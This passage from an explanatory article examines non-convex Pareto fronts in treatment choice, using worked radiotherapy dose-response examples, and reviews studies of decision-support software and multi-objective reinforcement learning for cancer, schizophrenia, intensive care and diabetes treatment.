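Let T(d) be the chance that a dose d controls the tumour, and N(d) the chance that it causes a complication in healthy tissue. Both rise with the dose. Put tumour control on the horizontal axis of a graph and freedom from complications, 1 − N(d), on the vertical axis. A small increase in dose moves the point to the right in proportion to T′(d) and down in proportion to N′(d), where the dash stands for the rate of change with dose. The steepness of the front is therefore

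N′(d)/T′(d)

which is the number of points of complications that each extra point of tumour control costs. If this ratio rises with the dose, the front gets steeper towards the right and bulges outwards. If the ratio falls, the front gets flatter and bends inwards. So the front is concave wherever N′(d)/T′(d) falls as the dose rises.

A common choice for both curves is the S-shaped logistic function:

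T(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − a₁)/s₁)) and N(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − a₂)/s₂))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the doses at which each chance reaches 50%, and a larger s makes a curve less steep. As the dose rises, T′ grows at a proportional rate of (1 − 2T)/s₁ and N′ at a rate of (1 − 2N)/s₂. Their ratio falls where

(1 − 2N)/s₂ < (1 − 2T)/s₁

If the two curves are equally steep, this condition reduces to N > T. It never holds when complications need a higher dose than tumour control does, so the front has no dent. If the steepness differs and the range of doses extends far enough, the front bends inwards at one end. This is the high-dose end if the complication curve is steeper, and the low-dose end if the tumour curve is steeper.

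In an example with invented numbers, tumour control reaches 50% at 60 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), with s₁ = 6, and complications reach 50% at 70 gray, with s₂ = 2. The highest possible dose is 80 gray.

| Dose (gray) | Tumour control | Complications | Complications per extra point of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 66% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 68 | 79% | 27% | 3.6 |
| 70 | 84% | 50% | 5.6 |
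| 71 | 86% | 62% | 5.9 |
| 72 | 88% | 73% | 5.6 |
| 76 | 94% | 95% | 2.2 |
| 80 | 97% | 99% | 0.6 |

The ratio peaks at about 71 gray. Above that dose, most patients already have the complication, so more radiation causes few additional cases.

Fixed weights skip every dose between about 68.5 and 80 gray, not only those above 71 gray. A straight line from the point for 80 gray touches the curve at about 68.5 gray, and every dose between the two lies below the line, by up to 11 percentage points. As the weight on tumour control passes about 0.81, the selected dose jumps from 68.5 to 80 gray, which raises tumour control from 81% to 97% and complications from 32% to 99%.

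How much it matters that weights skip some doses depends on the complication rate a doctor will accept. A doctor who accepts complications in up to 50% of patients would choose 70 gray, which controls 84.1% of tumours. The highest dose within that limit that any weights select is 68.5 gray, which controls 80.5%, so using weights lowers tumour control by 3.6 percentage points. With a limit of 30%, using weights does not lower tumour control.

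A patient who judges individual outcomes may also lose almost nothing by relying on weights. Suppose patients live only if the radiation controls the tumour, complications are independent of control, and life with complications is worth u, compared with 1 for life without them. As u rises, this patient's best dose rises to about 69.1 gray, then jumps to 80 gray when u passes about 0.77. The only doses this patient might want that weights can't select are between 68.5 and 69.1 gray, and settling for 68.5 gray lowers expected utility by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

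### The choice of scale

A planner can sometimes remove a non-convex part of a Pareto front by measuring the same results on a different scale. *A unifying framework for multi-criteria fluence map optimization models* (Romeijn, Dempsey and Li, 2004) gives conditions under which radiotherapy planners can turn non-convex criteria into convex ones without changing which plans are Pareto-optimal. The result covers tumour control and complication probabilities. It is about mathematical models of treatment plans and does not rely on fronts measured in patients.

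The dose example shows how this works. Replace the chance of tumour control by the logarithm of its odds, which is (d − 60)/6, and the chance of complications by its odds, which is exp((d − 70)/2). Both replacements rise whenever the original rises, so they can't change which doses dominate which. The weighted sum becomes

w(d − 60)/6 − (1 − w) exp((d − 70)/2)

The weighted sum has a single peak, at the dose d where exp((d − 70)/2) equals w/(3(1 − w)). A weight of 0.75 now selects 70 gray, and every other dose up to the maximum has a weight that selects it. The same approach works for regimen B, which lies above the line from A to C if we take logarithms of the three escape rates and leave survival unchanged.

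These scores are nonlinear in the original percentages, so their weights are no longer exchange rates between points of complications and points of tumour control. A patient with a fixed exchange rate between the two percentages still has no reason to choose 70 gray.

Researchers choosing a dose for a new drug sometimes ask doctors for the nonlinear score directly. Thall and Cook (2004), in *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs*, start from a few combinations of efficacy and toxicity that a doctor considers equally good. They draw a curve through these combinations, then a family of similar curves for better and worse results. Each new group of patients in the trial gets the dose whose estimated results lie on the best curve.

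Suppose a doctor considers three results equally good: 45% survival with all patients escaping severe side effects, 58% survival with 45% escaping them, and 100% survival with 25% escaping them. Any downward-sloping curve through these points passes below B but above A and C, so B is the best of the three regimens. Such curves represent the doctor's preferences and can be useful whether or not the results of the available doses form a dent.

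### Adjusting radiotherapy during treatment

Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, describe software that uses dose–response curves like these. Partway through a course of radiotherapy, ARCliDS recommends a daily dose for the rest of it. The basic score is

chance of tumour control × (1 − chance of complications)

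and a dose earns a bonus if its predicted results meet a clinical goal:

| Cancer | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | control above 70%, complications below 17.2% | control above 50%, complications below 50% |
| Liver | control above 90%, complications below 25% | control above 50%, complications below 50% |

The product is never more than 1, so the bonuses take priority. The software ranks doses that meet the stricter goal first, then those that meet only the looser one, and uses the product to choose among doses with the same bonus.

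For the invented dose curves, the product is highest at 65.5 gray, with 71% control and 10% complications. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.56 on tumour control selects the same dose, so a nonlinear score isn't needed here. For the three regimens, with survival in place of tumour control, the product gives the same ranking as the earlier rates of survival without severe side effects, and C ranks first with 0.36.

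The bonuses can reverse this. B earns no bonus when exactly 50% of its patients have severe side effects. If 49% did, B would be the only regimen to earn the smaller bonus, and it would outscore C by 1.31 to 0.36. A regimen in a dent can therefore have the highest score, but this may depend on a difference of one percentage point.

Niraula and colleagues had detailed data on 67 lung and 71 liver cancer patients. To get enough cases for training, they generated 10,000 synthetic patients and trained each version of the software on 4,000 of them. The resulting policy is deterministic because it always recommends the dose with the highest predicted score.

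They then compared its recommendations with the doses doctors had given the real patients. If a patient's tumour was controlled without complications, they counted a recommendation as good when it differed from the doctor's dose by no more than 10% of the maximum dose. By this standard, the software reproduced 36% of the good decisions for lung cancer and 50% for liver cancer. For patients with worse results, they checked only whether the recommendation went in the right direction, which meant a lower dose for anyone who had had a complication and a higher dose for anyone who had not but whose tumour had survived. The software improved 74% of these decisions for lung cancer and 30% for liver cancer.

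This is a weak test of the recommended doses, because any change in the right direction counts, whatever its size. It also provides little information about the shape of the front. An earlier version of the model, without a fixed shape for the curves, predicted physically impossible effects of dose, so Niraula and colleagues imposed logistic curves. Whether the front has a dent then depends on the steepness of the fitted curves, which the liver cancer data can hardly determine. Only one of the liver cancer patients had a tumour that the treatment failed to control, and only seven had complications. The patients with the highest radiation doses to the liver had no complications. The software could not meet the 90% and 25% goal for liver cancer, so Niraula and colleagues used the 50% goal instead.

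### How many patients it takes to see a dent

Small samples would be a problem even for the three regimens. B's distance below the line from A to C depends on six percentages, and a trial would estimate each of them with some error. If n patients receive each regimen, and survival and side effects are independent, the squared standard error of that distance is approximately

[ ¼(0.16 + 0.09) + 0.25 + 1.75² × (¼(0.16 + 0.24) + 0.24) ] / n ≈ 1.35/n

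The numbers in brackets, such as 0.16 and 0.25, are the variances of single yes-or-no outcomes. A and C each have a weight of one half because B is halfway between them, and 1.75 is the steepness of the line.

With 100 patients on each regimen, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, more than twice the depth of the dent. Even if B's true escape rate were 55%, exactly on the line, a trial of this size would put it at least five points below the line about a third of the time. Each regimen would need about 2,200 patients for a five-point gap to be twice the standard error.

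A small trial could just as easily put B above the line when it lies below, and a designer would then wrongly believe that weights can select it.

### Schizophrenia drugs under every weight

Researchers analysing clinical trials made the first attempts to find the best treatments for all weights at once. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) presents an algorithm meant to help patients and doctors whose priorities the analyst doesn't know. It works backwards from the last stage of treatment and finds, for each patient's condition, the treatments that are best under some weights and the exact weights at which the best treatment changes. For the three regimens, it would find the switch from C to A at 7/11.

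The algorithm relies on the fact that a fixed policy's score changes along a straight line as the weight changes. The best available score at each weight is the highest of these lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. For example, the best score among the regimens falls from 90 at a survival weight of 0 to 58.2 at 7/11, then rises to 80 at a weight of 1. But when Lizotte and colleagues estimated values by regression, some patients' results could count negatively towards a prediction, and the estimated graph for a treatment could then bend downwards.

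The algorithm's speed was tested on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,290 patients, three stages and three treatments per stage. Because the data were simulated, the tests could not provide evidence about the Pareto front for real drugs. A 2012 extension of the work used data from CATIE, an 18-month American trial of schizophrenia drugs with 1,460 patients.

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, returned to the CATIE data because they thought weighting the objectives removed too many options. In their example, two extreme treatments have values (1, 9) and (9, 1), and a moderate one has (4.9, 4.9). The moderate treatment is only 0.2 below the line between the other two, but no choice of weights selects it. They argue that a decision support system should show the doctor all three.

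In CATIE, most patients started on one of five drugs chosen at random, and many later switched. The two objectives were to reduce psychotic symptoms and to avoid a high body mass index, since several of these drugs cause weight gain. For patients with a wide range of starting conditions, the weighted-sum method recommended only olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better on body weight, rather than the more moderate drugs.

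| Method | Average number of drugs offered at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sums, with fixed preferences | 2.26 |
| Pareto dominance, with preferences that may change | 4.14 |
| Stricter rule that allows for any acceptable later choice | 2.56 |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding non-convex regions of the Pareto front in real treatment data. None of the methods chooses at random. Lizotte and Laber call their policies "non-deterministic" only because the software gives the doctor a list of options to choose from.

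The difference between 2.26 and 4.14 does not measure the effect of dents alone, because the second method also drops the assumption that a patient's preferences stay the same throughout treatment. It keeps a drug if at least one acceptable later plan leaves it undominated. The stricter rule keeps a drug only if it remains undominated whatever the doctor later chooses from the recommended list. Most of the extra options disappear under that rule, even though it also ignores small differences between drugs.

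Some of the dents could also be noise. Lizotte and Laber's rules don't include the uncertainty of the estimates, which they leave to future work. If the 1,460 patients were split equally among the five drugs, each drug would have about 290. For yes-or-no outcomes like those of the three regimens, the standard error of a dent would then be about seven points. The measures in CATIE are more informative than yes-or-no outcomes, which reduces the error, and adjusting for each patient's starting condition reduces it further. But if olanzapine and ziprasidone looked slightly better in the data than they are, the line between them would be too high, and the other drugs would seem to lie in a dent.

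Lizotte and Laber used linear regression at both stages of treatment, which can cause errors that a larger trial would not remove. Wang and Tom (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that even if a linear model is right for the last stage, the correct model for the stage before it is usually far from linear, because the best final treatment switches as the patient's condition changes.

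Both objectives here are percentiles, which compare patients' final results with the range of results at the start of the trial. A drug that lies in a dent in the Pareto front on this scale might not lie in one if the objectives were the symptom score and body weight themselves.

### Simulated cancer and intensive care

Simulating a disease avoids the shortage of patients, since researchers can run the simulation as often as they like. In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu simulated six months of cancer treatment. Each month the software chose one of four drug doses based on the tumour's size and toxicity.

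They compared weighted sums with a reward learned from preferences between pairs of simulated treatments. If only one treatment kept the patient alive, it was the preferred one. If both did, the preferred one was the treatment with less remaining tumour and toxicity. The software learned a reward for each step that would reproduce these preferences, and then learned a policy from it. These are averages over ten runs:

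| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Fixed reward for survival only | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum found | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Learned reward, survival only | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Learned reward, both goals | 31.7% | 0.43 |

The learned reward did better than the best weighted sum on both measures. Xu and colleagues tried 37 combinations of weights in a version with separate objectives for survival, tumour size and toxicity, and these also gave disappointing survival. They attribute the poor results to interference between the objectives during training.

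Their table supports this explanation better than it supports a dent in the front. The learned reward raised survival from 27.0% to 31.5% even when survival was the only goal, and a dent cannot explain that gain because a problem with one objective has no trade-off front. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights also cannot be worse than another policy on every objective, so if the averages are accurate, the learner had not found the best policy for its weights. Survival under the weighted sum varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues did not measure the shape of the front, and their policies could choose doses at random, which might have removed any dent.

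It is hard even to evaluate a policy from hospital records. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, used intensive care records to train software that balances survival against length of stay. They compared three methods that take the weights as an input with three trained once, on equal weights. They tested 11 settings of the weights, from no weight on survival to all of it.

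Since nobody could try the policies on patients, Bansal and Sharma estimated their scores in two ways. Weighted importance sampling gives more influence to past patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would. Fitted Q evaluation trains a second model to predict the policy's results. The two disagreed about which method was better. With all the weight on survival, importance sampling gave 0.913 to the most successful of the adjustable methods, a decision transformer, and 0.664 to an older method called DDQN. Fitted Q evaluation gave them 0.529 and 0.574, which reverses the order. (A decision transformer treats a patient's record as a sequence and predicts the next treatment.)

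The confidence intervals from importance sampling were also very wide. At this setting, the interval was 0.62 wide for the decision transformer and 0.92 wide, around an estimate of 0.707, for another adjustable method.

The best achievable weighted score is a convex function of the survival weight, which provides a further check. The decision transformer's scores, estimated by importance sampling, were 0.560, 0.881 and 0.912 at survival weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If these were the best achievable scores, the middle one could be at most 0.736, the average of the other two. So either the estimates are inaccurate or some of the policies are not the best for their weights.

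Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer can learn varied policies along the Pareto front. But their tables give only weighted scores, not separate results for survival and length of stay, so readers can't tell from them where the policies lie on the front or whether any part of it is non-convex. All the methods also aim for a weighted sum, and the evaluation allows policies that choose actions at random.

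Some recent work on personalised treatment still optimises a single measure of a treatment's quality. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) does this, and discusses only in theory how to add toxicity or cost, by weighting them or setting a cap.

### Diabetes and differences between patients

The usual statistical approach to treatment sequences also starts from one outcome. Wang and Tom define a treatment regime as a series of deterministic rules, one for each decision, and the best regime as the one with the highest average final outcome. To account for side effects, an analyst has to include them in that outcome or limit them separately.

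In *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) maximise the total benefit while keeping the average risk at each stage below a cap. They argue that combined scores are often subjective and can't strictly control risk. Their method also produces deterministic rules.

They applied it to 1,360 patients from DURABLE, a trial of insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. The benefit was the fall in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months. The risk was hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which more intensive treatment makes more frequent. They split the data at random 100 times, learning rules from one half and testing them on the other. With no cap on risk in the second stage, the median results were:

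| Cap on first-stage risk | First-stage risk in test patients | Fall in HbA1c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.893 | 0.832 | 1.598 |
| 0.948 | 0.832 | 1.605 |
| 1.005 | 0.922 | 1.620 |
| none | 1.040 | 1.713 |

Without a cap, the rules started every patient on the more intensive treatment, a twice-daily insulin mix. With a cap of 1.005, about half the patients got it, and the risk fell by about a tenth.

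These results seem to show a dent, but it is smaller than the variation between random splits. At a risk of 0.922, the third row has a fall in HbA1c of 1.62, while a straight line between the second and last rows would give about 1.65. Across splits, the fall in HbA1c for these rows typically deviated from its median by 0.05 to 0.07.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the dent. Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio of the more intensive treatment's benefit to its extra risk varies continuously from patient to patient. Suppose a doctor gives the intensive treatment first to the patients with the highest ratio. Each time the cap on risk rises, the patients who newly qualify gain less for the same extra risk than those who qualified before. The average benefit therefore rises more and more slowly as the cap rises, so the front can't bend inwards. This argument also needs their assumption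 that the risk at each stage depends only on the current treatment, which fails if harm builds up over time.

Differences between patients can thus do the work of a coin toss. Suppose that half the patients who might get the three regimens are younger and half are older, with these results:

| | Younger: survive | Younger: escape | Older: survive | Older: escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 35% | 70% | 5% |
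| C | 45% | 90% | 35% | 90% |

The averages for A and C are the same as before. If the doctor gives A to the younger patients and C to the older ones, 62.5% of all patients survive and 62.5% escape severe side effects. This is better on both counts than giving everyone B or tossing a coin between A and C. The choice depends on age, which affects how well the treatments work, rather than on chance.

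That would satisfy a hospital responsible for average results. But an older patient on C has a 35% chance of surviving, and may still want B. The relevant front for this patient is the one for older patients, which may have a dent even when the hospital's overall front has none. Lizotte and Laber estimated fronts for patients in a given condition, while the caps in the diabetes study apply to averages over all patients. The two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about dents without contradicting each other.
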